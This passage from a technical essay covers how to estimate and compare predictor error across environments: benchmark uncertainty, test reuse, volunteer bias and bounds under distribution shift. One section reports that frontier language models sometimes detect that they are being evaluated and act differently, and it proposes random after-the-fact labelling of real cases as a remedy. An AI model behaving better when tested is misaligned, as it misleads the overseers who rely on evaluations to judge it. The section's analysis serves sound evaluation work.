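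Pairing helps less when an algorithm's advantage depends on the environment. On TerraIncognita, with settings chosen by leave-one-environment-out validation, ERM reached 46.2% ± 0.2 and Group DRO, which gives more weight to environments with larger errors, reached 42.5% ± 0.2. Based on the printed errors, the 3.7-point difference is 13 times its standard error. But Group DRO's accuracy differed from ERM's by −15.7, −0.1, +2.6 and −1.7 points at the four locations. With locations as the unit of sampling, the standard error is 4.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The repeats are convincing evidence that Group DRO did worse at the first location, but they can't show whether it would do worse at a new one.

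The same calculation is possible for each of the eight alternatives to ERM on the five datasets in the table, using settings chosen on withheld images from the training environments. The paired t-interval excludes zero in 11 of the 40 comparisons. ERM does better in nine of these, and the alternative does better in two (Mixup on Office-Home, and DANN, which trains features that make the environment hard to predict, on VLCS). Chance alone would produce about one in each direction. The 40 comparisons aren't independent, because the eight on each dataset share the same ERM results, and none of the 11 differences would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests. Still, the pattern agrees with the main conclusion of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found that no algorithm improved on ERM's average over the seven datasets by more than one point.

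With four environments, one algorithm winning in all of them is weak evidence that it is better, unless the differences are roughly normal. If two algorithms were equally likely to win in each environment, one or the other would win all four 12.5% of the time, and all six 3.1% of the time if there were six. A test that only counts wins therefore can't reach the usual 5% significance level on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home or TerraIncognita, which have four environments each. It can on DomainNet, which has six, and there ERM was more accurate than Group DRO in every environment, by 7.4 points on average.

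Hoeffding's inequality is even less useful for differences between two error rates than for accuracies, because a difference can range from −1 to 1, which doubles the radius to 1.36 for four environments. Methods that adapt to the variance, such as the betting method, can benefit from pairing once the differences are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, but they also need more than a handful of environments.

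The same question applies to datasets when results are averaged over several of them. The method of Dong and colleagues owed most of its gain over ERM to coloured digits. It also beat CORAL, an older algorithm that matches the means and covariances of features across environments. Its lead over CORAL averaged two points across DomainBed's seven datasets, with 13.4 points on coloured digits and between −0.1 and 0.5 on each of the other six. If we treat the seven datasets as the sample, the average lead has a standard error of 1.9 points. The result is good evidence that the method handles misleading colours better than CORAL, but little evidence of how the two would compare on a new dataset of another kind.

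### Random and hand-picked test environments

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. Their test sets range from one hospital to more than a thousand reviewers:

| Dataset | Environment | Training | Validation | Test | Choice of test environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 3 | 1 | 1 | Most visually distinctive |
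| PovertyMap | Country | 13–14 | 4–5 | 4–5 | Random, in five versions |
| iWildCam | Camera | 243 | 32 | 48 | Random |
| Amazon | Reviewer | 1,252 | 1,334 | 1,334 | Random |

WILDS reports standard deviations across training runs, while DomainBed reports standard errors, so their uncertainty figures are not directly comparable.

Camelyon17 is the benchmark closest to the hospital example. The task is to detect tumour tissue in small patches of microscope slides. ERM's accuracy, averaged over 10 training runs, was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. Treating the 85,054 test patches as independent would give a standard error of 0.16 points, and the variation between training runs gives a standard error of 2.0 points. The error from the choice of hospital can't be estimated from the test hospital alone, because a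 sample variance requires at least two hospitals. With the validation hospital included, the 95% t-interval extends 93 points either way, which is too wide to be useful.

Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital because its patches looked the most different, rather than drawing it at random. This makes it a demanding test of algorithms, but accuracy there is probably a pessimistic estimate of accuracy at a typical hospital. They warn that even testing at one new hospital may be insufficient, because results vary so widely between hospitals.

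The ranking of algorithms also differs between the two hospitals. CORAL was 1.3 points more accurate than ERM at the validation hospital and 10.8 points less accurate at the test hospital. Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation were also more accurate than ERM at the validation hospital and less accurate at the test hospital. The gains at the validation hospital were small enough to be noise between training runs, but a reader who saw only those results would have no warning of the reversal.

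A predictor can also score low in a new environment because the examples there are harder, rather than because it is poorly adapted to them. To separate these causes, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so most of the shortfall came from unfamiliarity. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to know whether better training could help, but not for estimating average risk, where errors count the same whether the slides are difficult or unfamiliar.

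In iWildCam, cameras were assigned at random, so the 32 validation cameras and the 48 test cameras are two samples from the same population, which fits the meta-distribution that Eastwood and colleagues assume. Comparing accuracy on the two samples gives a direct check on the size of the environment error. The same ERM networks had an average accuracy of 62.7% on the validation cameras and 71.6% on the test cameras. The gap of 8.9 points is several times the standard deviation between training runs, which is about 2.5 points, and tuning the networks on the validation cameras would, if anything, have raised their accuracy there. Koh and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the share of photographs with no animal, which happened to be lower among the validation cameras.

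Both figures differ from the test estimate defined for the hospitals. The average is over photographs, and each camera supplies between 1 and 8,494 of them, so a few cameras can dominate. The benchmark's main score, macro F1, differs more. It combines a network's precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, which gives rare animals as much weight as common ones. This is sensible for conservation, but the bounds for average risk do not apply to the score because it is not a mean of losses over cameras. To get such a bound, an evaluator would have to compute the error rate at each camera. With 48 cameras, Hoeffding's two-sided radius would be 0.20.

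PovertyMap is unusual because its reported standard deviations include variation from the choice of test environments. The task is to predict the wealth of African villages from satellite images, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five different sets of test countries. For each set, they calculated the correlation between predicted and actual wealth separately for urban and rural areas and took the lower value. These values averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across the sets. Koh and colleagues caution that such standard deviations can make comparisons of algorithms look noisier than they are, because some sets of countries are harder for every algorithm. Publishing the difference between algorithms for each set, as well as the separate averages, would solve this problem.

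### When the environments are a complete list

In FMoW, another WILDS dataset, a network identifies the use of land or buildings in satellite images. The dataset divides the world into five regions, all of which appear in training. Because these regions cover the whole world, treating them as a random sample would add uncertainty about other regions when there are none. The test images come from a new period, 2016 or later, while the training images date from before 2013.

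| Region | ERM accuracy, before 2013 | ERM accuracy, 2016 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

Africa had the second-highest accuracy in the earlier period and by far the lowest in the later one. An evaluator with only the first column could not have predicted this, no matter how many images each region supplied. The test has five regions but only one later period, so it provides a sample of one for estimating how the network will do in another period. The same limit applies to comparisons between algorithms. ERM was more accurate than all three alternatives in all five regions, but these results all come from the same years, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence about the future.

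Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which standard networks did substantially worse out of distribution, so the ten datasets are not a random sample of possible shifts either. They also examined shifts that caused no large drop, including some across places in road scenes and across users in restaurant and business reviews, but left them out. This selection makes sense for a project meant to encourage better algorithms, but it makes the average drop across WILDS larger than the drop to expect from a shift that nobody selected for its severity.

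### A thousand reviewers

A large random sample of environments, such as the one in the Amazon dataset, can pin down average accuracy to within a few points. In this dataset, a small language model, DistilBERT, predicts a review's star rating from its text. Each reviewer is an environment with 75 test reviews, so the average accuracy over reviews equals the average over reviewers. ERM's accuracy was 71.9%. With 1,334 test reviewers, Hoeffding's two-sided radius is 3.7 points, so the average accuracy for reviewers of this kind is between 68.2% and 75.6% with 95% confidence, however accuracy varies between reviewers.

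The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the spread. The reviewer at the 10th percentile had an accuracy of 53.8%, compared with the 65.4% that Koh and colleagues calculated for reviewers who differed only by chance. If the measured accuracies were roughly normal, their standard deviation would be about 14 points, of which chance in the choice of 75 reviews explains only a small part. The standard error of the mean is then 0.39 points and the 95% interval is 71.9% ± 0.8. Treating the 100,050 reviews as independent would give a standard error of 0.14, so grouping by reviewer widens the interval by a factor of 2.7. (One table in the paper lists 662 test reviewers, apparently because its rows are in the wrong order. With 662, the interval would be ± 1.1.)

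Accuracy was 72.7% on a second random sample of 1,334 reviewers, used for validation. This differs from the first sample's result by 0.8 points, about 1.5 times the expected standard error of 0.55, which is consistent with chance variation between samples of this size. The same difference would have looked significant if compared with the standard deviation between training runs, which is 0.1 or 0.2 points. The sample is also large enough to detect a participation gap. Accuracy was 74.7% on new reviews by people whose other reviews were in the training data, 2.8 points higher than for unseen reviewers. That gap is about four times the standard error.

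The benchmark's official score is the 10th-percentile accuracy across reviewers, and its printed errors can be misleading in another way. Each reviewer has 75 reviews, so a reviewer's accuracy can only be a multiple of 1.33 points. Group DRO's score of 53.3% has a printed standard deviation of 0.0 because all three training runs scored 40 correct out of 75. That figure leaves out the uncertainty from sampling reviewers, which is more than a point either way under the same normal approximation.

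All these figures apply only to the sampled population, people with at least 150 reviews after filtering, so they don't cover someone who has written three.

### Language models and agents

Language-model and agent evaluations often have the same structure, with questions grouped by passage or tasks grouped by application. The factor of 2.7 for Amazon reviewers is within the range Miller found for language-model benchmarks. The groups are likely to matter at least as much in agent benchmarks with many tasks but few applications.

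Suppose that an agent attempts 10 tasks in each of eight families, such as spreadsheets, travel booking and software repair, and succeeds at 90%, 80%, 80%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 10% of them. These are invented figures. The overall success rate is 55%, and its standard error depends on what the evaluator allows to vary:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 80 independent tasks | 5.6 points |
| New tasks from the same eight families | 4.7 points |
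| Cluster bootstrap, resampling families | 9.2 points |
| Simple formula, S/√K | 9.8 points |
| Hierarchical bootstrap, resampling families and then tasks | 10.3 points |

The second row treats the families as fixed, as the 2026 study of computer-use agents did with apps, so it supports conclusions about these eight families only. To draw conclusions about a wider range of work, the evaluator needs one of the last three rows. The hierarchical bootstrap's double counting of noise adds more here than it did for the hospitals, because each family has only 10 tasks.

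With eight families, the t-interval runs from 32% to 78%. An interval of ±1.96 hierarchical standard errors would be slightly narrower, 35% to 75%, because it does not account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few families. Even with unlimited tasks from these eight families, the standard error would be about 8.4 points.

A comparison between two agents can still be fairly precise. If a second agent succeeded at 90%, 90%, 80%, 80%, 60%, 50%, 50% and 20% of the tasks in the same eight families, its average lead would be 10 points. Taking the difference within each family gives that lead a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 13 points if the agents had faced separate sets of families. The 95% interval for the lead is 4 to 16 points, which is reasonable evidence that the second agent is better on average across such families, even though the evaluator knows either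 agent's success rate only to within about 20 points.

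## When the guarantees do not hold

The intervals and bounds for the hospital test assume that the developer fixed the classifier beforehand and that the 20 hospitals are independent draws from the population in which the classifier will be used. If either assumption fails, the formulas still return the same numbers, and the failure may not be visible in the 20 results. Some failures make the estimate less precise, and a wider radius can allow for them. Others change the value the estimate approaches as hospitals are added, so a larger test doesn't correct the error.

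### Choosing a predictor on the test hospitals

Suppose the developer tests 100 finished versions of the classifier at the same 20 hospitals and keeps the one with the lowest error rate. The Hoeffding bound must now hold for all 100 versions at once, which raises its one-sided radius from 0.27 to √(ln(100/0.05)/40) = 0.44.

The typical error is much smaller than that. If every version had an average risk of 0.20, the lowest of 100 independent estimates would average about 0.15, by the same calculation as for the 100 classifiers at the 12 source hospitals. But versions of one classifier tend to do badly at the same hospitals, so their estimates are correlated. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated model search, divides the error in each candidate's score into a part shared by all candidates, because they face the same test data, and a part specific to that candidate. Only the specific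 part affects which candidate is selected. If the estimates for any two versions had a correlation of 0.9, the specific part would have a standard deviation of 0.020 × √0.1 = 0.006, and the lowest estimate would average about 0.184.

In simulations of language-model benchmarks, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that scoring the best candidate on the same data used to select it inflated its score by 1.5 percentage points with 3 candidates and by 4.0 with 50. A team that tries more candidates therefore gains an advantage even if its candidates are no better. Repeatedly splitting the data, with one part used for selection and another for scoring, kept the bias within 0.4 points.

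For the hospital test, the evaluator could select a version at 10 hospitals and report its error rate at the other 10. This estimate is unbiased, but its standard error rises from 0.020 to 0.028. Hoeffding's radius is 0.39 for 10 hospitals, compared with 0.44 for choosing among 100 versions at all 20. In general, splitting the hospitals in half gives the smaller radius when there are more than 1/δ candidates, or 20 at 95% confidence. On synthetic leaderboards, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that splitting left an average bias of only 0.06 points, but the adjusted scores varied more and their typical error was larger than with a bootstrap correction that does not split the data.

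The evaluator has to split the data by hospital. If the evaluator selected on 100 images from each of the 20 hospitals and reported the error rate on the other 100, the selected version would still be one that happened to suit those 20 hospitals. With 100 independent candidates, the reported rate would be too low by about 0.043, compared with 0.050 without a split.

### Repeated testing

The correction for 100 versions applies only if all 100 were listed before the test. A developer who revises the classifier after seeing a result and tests it again on the same hospitals may be testing a version that was not on the list. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that one can still obtain guarantees by limiting how much information the test releases, measured by its description length.

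Suppose the developer tests 10 versions in succession and learns only whether each one beat the previous best. If the developer revises by a fixed rule, there are 2 possible second versions, 4 possible third versions, and 512 possible tenth versions. Across all 10 rounds there are 1,023 possible versions, which gives a Hoeffding radius of 0.50. If the evaluator instead reports the exact number of wrong labels, each report can take 4,001 values, and the radius for 10 versions is 1.39, which is vacuous.

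Another approach is to add random noise to each reported accuracy, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest for benchmarks with several environments. This method, from differential privacy, limits how much a reported accuracy can reveal about any one data point. For the hospital test, the data point to protect is a whole hospital, which can change the mean error rate by up to 1/20. The noise would have to be roughly that large, more than twice the standard error, so the method is better suited to tests with hundreds or thousands of environments.

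Reuse has done less harm in practice than the worst case allows. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, image datasets that had been reused for years, and found that models were much less accurate on them. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reviews this work and attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images, not to overfitting through reuse. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests that similarity between models is part of the reason reuse did less harm, just as correlation between versions of the hospital classifier reduces the bias. It also reports that newer models, which had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets, still did better on the new ones. However, the original test sets contain at least 10,000 images each, so these findings are weak evidence about repeated testing at 20 hospitals.

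### Benchmark results that use the test environment

DomainBed, the image benchmark of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, offers three ways to choose an algorithm's settings. One of them uses labelled images from the test environment, and it can change the results considerably. The table compares empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with invariant risk minimisation (IRM):

| Images used to choose settings | ERM, wildlife cameras | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
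|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld from the training environments | 47.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One training environment left out in turn | 46.2% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| From the test environment | 52.7% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On coloured digits, IRM is 11.7 points better than ERM when the settings are chosen using images from the test environment, but 0.2 points worse when they are chosen using withheld training images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider selection on the test environment a valid way to benchmark. They include it with a limit of 20 combinations of settings per algorithm, and they score the chosen network on images not used to choose it. The resulting scores are therefore fair estimates for a developer who has labelled images from the new environment, but not for one who has none.

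The benchmark scores of Dong and colleagues also come from this kind of selection. They defend it by arguing that earlier work did the same, that source environments can favour misleading features such as colour, and that a developer can usually label a few images before deployment. The last reason is a good one for a hospital that will tune the classifier on its own images.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured the accuracy gained by selecting settings on test environments instead of training environments, using two larger image datasets. The gain was 0.07 to 1.26 points when each test environment could have its own settings, and it fell by 35% to 79% when one choice of settings had to serve three test environments. Reserving a separate environment for selection avoids the problem. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization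 in Clinical Settings* (2021) includes this among its procedures because developers can't realistically expect to have the test environment.

Pretraining can also expose a network to the test data. Yu and colleagues note that many benchmark environments consist of photographs much like those in ImageNet, on which most of the networks were pretrained. On Office-Home, a network that kept its pretrained features and trained only its last layer reached 67.9%, while one trained in full on the source environments reached 65.5%, so it is hard to credit the score to the training algorithm. Pretraining does not bias an estimate of average risk if the evaluator draws the test environments at random and none of their data were in the pretraining set. If the pretraining set included images from the test hospitals, the predictor would not be fixed.

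### Hospitals that resemble one another

Suppose the evaluator recruited the 20 hospitals through five chains, four from each, and the measured error rates of two hospitals in the same chain have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 20 hospitals give as precise an estimate as 20/2.5 = 8 independent ones. If each rate has a variance of 0.0080, the standard error of the mean error rate is 0.032 instead of 0.020.

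The evaluator can handle this by treating each chain as one observation. With five chain means and that standard error, the 95% t-interval for the average risk runs from 0.11 to 0.29, about twice as wide as the interval that ignores the chains. A guarantee that assumes only a bounded loss must use a sample size of 5, because the correlation within a chain is unknown and could be as high as 1, and Hoeffding's radius is then 0.55.

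Chains cause no problem if the evaluator draws hospitals one at a time from the whole register. Two sampled hospitals may have the same owner, but drawing the first did not make the second more likely to come from that chain. The correlation arises when one decision adds several hospitals to the sample, for example when a chain's head office agrees to take part.

A condition that all 20 hospitals share is harder to detect. If the evaluator tests every hospital during the same flu season, the season can raise or lower all the error rates together without changing the spread between them. Suppose that, over many possible seasons, any two hospitals' error rates have a correlation of 0.1. The 20 hospitals then estimate the risk over all seasons about as precisely as 7 independent ones would, and no number of hospitals tested in one season can do better than 10 independent ones. The evaluator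 would have to repeat the test in other seasons.

### Hospitals that volunteered

Many evaluators test wherever they have contacts. If hospital D joins the test with probability p_D, the test estimate approaches

E[ p_D L_D(w) ] / E[ p_D ] = L(w) + Cov( p_D, L_D(w) ) / E[ p_D ]

as the number of hospitals grows. This has the same form as the size-weighted risk, with willingness to take part in place of the number of images.

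For example, suppose the register consists of hospitals like the 20 in the table, in equal numbers, and hospitals in the half with lower error rates are three times as likely to volunteer. The mean error rate is 0.134 in the low half and 0.266 in the high half, so the estimate approaches 0.167 instead of 0.20. With 20 volunteers, Hoeffding's radius of 0.27 is wide enough to cover the bias. With 5,000, the radius would be 0.017, and the upper bound of about 0.184 would almost certainly be too low.

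An evaluator who knows what makes hospitals volunteer can weight each result by 1/p_D, but the probabilities are usually guesses. Drawing hospitals at random and recording the refusals is more dependable. If 30 hospitals were drawn and only the 20 tested ones agreed, the mean error rate of all 30 would be between 0.13 (if the classifier made no errors at the other 10) and 0.47 (if it mislabelled every image there). If none of the 10 had a higher error rate than the worst tested hospital, the mean would be at most 0.28. The evaluator would then add the usual margin for having drawn only 30 hospitals.

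If the test hospitals were not drawn at random, one can still define the meta-distribution as "hospitals of the kind that volunteer". The estimate may be accurate for that population, but a developer who plans to sell to every hospital needs to know how volunteering hospitals differ from hospitals in general.

### Deployment in a different population

Suppose a developer tests the classifier in one country and installs it in another. Let ν′ be the meta-distribution there and L′(w) the average risk under it. Write a(D) for the density ratio, which is how many times as common a hospital like D is under ν′ as under ν. Its mean under ν is 1, so

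L′(w) − L(w) = E[ (a(D) − 1)(L_D(w) − L(w)) ], where D ~ ν.

The chi-square divergence, χ², is the mean of (a(D) − 1)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|L′(w) − L(w)| ≤ √( χ² τ² ).

The same shift therefore does less damage to a predictor whose risk varies little between environments. If half the hospitals on the register became twice as common and the rest disappeared, χ² would be 1. With an average risk of 0.20 and τ² = 0.0072, the new average risk would be at most 0.20 + 0.085 = 0.285. The average risk and τ² are both estimates, and at the upper ends of their separate 95% intervals, 0.24 and 0.016, the limit would be 0.37.

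A limit on the density ratio itself gives a different bound. If no kind of hospital becomes more than twice as common, the worst possible ν′ doubles the weight of the worst half of hospitals and drops the others. The 10 highest measured error rates average 0.266. With a maximum ratio of 4, only the worst quarter keeps any weight, and its measured error rates average 0.322.

A shift can change the share of very poor results much more than it changes the mean. In the sample, 15% of hospitals have an error rate of 0.30 or more. If that were the true share, a shift with χ² = 1 could raise it to 0.15 + √(0.15 × 0.85) = 0.51.

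Najafi and colleagues use this reasoning to derive certificates, which are upper bounds calculated from test results. They measure the shift with an f-divergence, the mean of f(a(D)) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Setting f(a) = (a − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence, and f(a) = a ln a gives KL divergence. Each client reports its ordinary loss once. The server then searches for the weights α_k that maximize the weighted mean loss, while keeping the mean weight close to 1 and the mean of f(α_k) close to an assumed limit ε. A second certificate similarly bounds the share of clients whose loss exceeds a threshold.

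Both certificates allow for sampling error, and their radii shrink as clients and examples are added. But like the bound that assumes no shift, whose radius was 0.51 for the 20 hospitals, they are too wide to be useful unless the network has many clients.

### Environments of a new kind

None of these limits applies if the new population includes hospitals with a scanner that no hospital on the original register owns. These hospitals have probability zero under ν, so the density ratio and χ² are infinite. If the developer knows that they make up at most a share q of the new population, and the rest still follow ν, the average risk is at most (1 − q)L(w) + q. With q = 0.05 and L(w) = 0.20, this bound is 0.24.

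Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure the shift with the Hellinger distance, which stays between 0 and 1 even when the new distribution includes cases that were impossible under the old one. Their bound requires only the mean and variance of a bounded loss, with no access to the predictor's internals. They developed it for shifts in a distribution over examples, but it also applies when each observation is a hospital's risk. At a Hellinger distance of 0.1, the upper bound on the classifier's new average risk is 0.24.

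For the shift that keeps only half of the hospitals, the Hellinger distance is 0.54 and the bound is 0.68, compared with 0.285 from the chi-square divergence. The Hellinger bound is higher because, in a population at the same distance, half of the hospitals could be new, with an error rate as high as 1.

The Wasserstein certificate of Najafi and colleagues also permits new kinds of environment but requires them to be near the old ones. Here the Wasserstein distance measures how far whole environments move, not single examples. A new scanner that adds a faint stamp to every image would produce a small Wasserstein distance, although χ² would be infinite. To compute the certificate, the server queries each client for the worst loss on any distribution within a distance ρ_k of its data. It divides the total allowed movement among the clients to maximize the mean loss.

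The penalty is smaller for a predictor that is robust to small changes, whereas a simpler method would add the same penalty to every predictor. The certificate covers only the average risk, and its budget includes a sampling allowance that can exceed the shift itself. For 20 hospitals at 95% confidence, this allowance is 0.55 times an unspecified constant in the theorem.

To test the certificates, Najafi and colleagues built pairs of client populations from CIFAR-10 photographs. In one pair, the first population had more high-resolution images and the second more low-resolution ones. In another, the populations differed in how colourful their images were. The bounds calculated from the first population held in the second and were close to the actual distribution of losses. The researchers also simulated Wasserstein shifts by distorting images from four datasets. The bounds held there too,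 even when the researchers applied them to the distribution of losses, an extension they had not proved.

### How anyone could know the size of the shift

The researchers constructed both populations in these experiments and plotted certificates for several values of ε. A developer entering a new country does not control the populations. Najafi and colleagues treat ε as known and warn that certificates could create a false sense of robustness if nobody checks the assumptions behind them.

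Public information can give a lower bound on the size of a shift. Suppose half the hospitals on the original register are small, compared with 80% in the new country. The density ratios are 1.6 for small hospitals and 0.4 for large ones, which gives χ² = 0.36. The full χ² can't be lower, because grouping hospitals by size alone discards information. It may well be higher, since hospitals of the same size can differ in their scanners or patients.

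If size were the only relevant difference, the evaluator would not need a worst-case bound. With an error rate of 0.25 at small hospitals and 0.15 at large ones, the new average would be 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.23. The chi-square bound for the same shift is 0.25.

Past experience could suggest an upper limit on the change in average risk. A company that had already moved similar classifiers between ten pairs of countries could look at how much the average risk changed each time. But it would then be treating those moves as a sample from a population of moves, with K = 10, so the earlier questions about random selection and independence would apply to them too.

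Calculating how large a shift would overturn a decision is often more useful. If a health ministry will accept an average error rate of up to 0.30, the chi-square bound protects its decision as long as χ² is below 0.10²/0.0072, or about 1.4. In terms of density ratios, the decision holds as long as no kind of hospital becomes more than about three times as common. People who know the new country can judge whether that is plausible without having to specify an exact ε.

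### Predictors that react to being tested

A test can also be unrepresentative because people or systems behave differently during it. Staff at a test hospital might take more care with their images than usual. By 2026, developers had found that frontier language models sometimes detect that they are being evaluated. A model that does so may behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

Drawing environments at random does not solve this problem. The evaluator has sampled hospitals or tasks under test conditions, so the test result is an unbiased estimate of the average risk under those conditions. Testing in more environments only makes that estimate more precise.

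The difference between the measured error rate and the error rate in ordinary use depends on how well the system can tell the two settings apart. Suppose an AI system treats 60% of test cases and 10% of ordinary cases as tests, and that its error rate is 0.10 on cases it treats as tests and 0.20 on all others. The measured error rate will be 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14, but the rate in ordinary use will be 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.19.

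For any loss between 0 and 1, the gap is at most the total variation distance between test cases and ordinary cases. This distance equals the largest difference any detector could achieve between its rates of correct detections and false alarms. In the example it is at least 0.5, so the guarantee would be nearly useless even though the actual gap is only 0.05. An evaluator who tries and fails to build a detector has not shown that the distance is small, because the system under test may use clues the evaluator missed. An agent that works for hours also sees many more clues than a classifier that receives one image.

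The most direct remedy is to let the system handle real cases and choose at random afterwards which ones to label. The system cannot treat the chosen cases differently, because nobody had chosen them when it made its predictions. This requires some deployment before the estimate exists, so the first sites need safeguards, such as a doctor who reads every image independently.

### Estimating the error at one hospital without labels

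A hospital about to adopt the classifier usually has plenty of its own images but no correct labels for them. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg use such images to bound the error in one new environment. Their method relies on an assumption about how the correct labels relate to the images, rather than on the environment being a random draw.

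The method trains a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the first on data from the original source and to disagree with it as often as possible on the new images. If even a critic trained for this purpose can't disagree much more often on the new images, the correct labels probably don't either. The key assumption is that the disagreement between classifier and correct labels rises no more, from the old data to the new, than the disagreement between classifier and critic. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate at the new hospital is then at most

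(error rate on old data) + (disagreement on new images − disagreement on old images) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ).

Here n_S and n_T are the numbers of old and new images set aside to measure these quantities. In the hospital example, the evaluator could train the critic on half of the 4,000 labelled test images and keep the other 2,000 for measurement. Suppose the classifier's error rate on those 2,000 images is 0.20, and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 3% of them and on 18% of 1,000 images from the new hospital. At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.42.

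The assumption can fail in ways that are undetectable from unlabelled images. Suppose all the labelled images came from hospital 1, and the new hospital were its counterpart from earlier, with the same images but swapped labels. The critic could not disagree with the classifier more often there than at hospital 1, so the bound would be close to 0.08 when the true error rate was 0.92. Conversely, if each hospital's scanner left its own stamp on the images, a critic could use the stamp to disagree only at the new hospital, and the bound would be vacuous even if the stamp had no effect on the classifier.

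Rosenfeld and Garg compared their method with four others, which estimate accuracy from how confident the classifier is in its predictions. They used 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. The table gives the share of shifts for which the true error did not exceed the predicted error:

| Method | True error within prediction | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 0.109 |
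| Difference of confidences | 17% | 0.106 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 29% | 0.067 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 26% | 0.070 |
| Critic using the classifier's output scores | 99% | 0.149 |
| Critic using all its features | 100% | 0.281 |

The confidence-based methods are designed to give an accurate estimate rather than an upper bound. Without systematic error, their estimates would be too low about half the time, but they were too low for at least 71% of shifts. Their typical errors were smaller than the critic's, so they may be better for ranking hospitals by likely difficulty.

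The table leaves out networks trained to make the source and target environments look alike. For those, the share covered by the critic with output scores fell to 75%. This training removes the differences that a critic needs in order to disagree on the new images, so the bound can be low even when the error is not. A developer who follows the advice of Dong and colleagues to align representations across environments may therefore make this check less reliable.

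One can test the key assumption afterwards with labels for the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg confirmed it with high probability for more than half of their datasets and never found strong evidence against it. They also tried to correct the confidence-based methods by adjusting each one until it reached a chosen coverage on all but one dataset. On the remaining dataset, the adjusted methods fell slightly short of that coverage.

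The critic's 99% coverage is an average over shifts that researchers selected. Reading it as the probability that the bound will hold at the next hospital requires assuming that the hospital's shift comes from the same population as the shifts in the 11 datasets.
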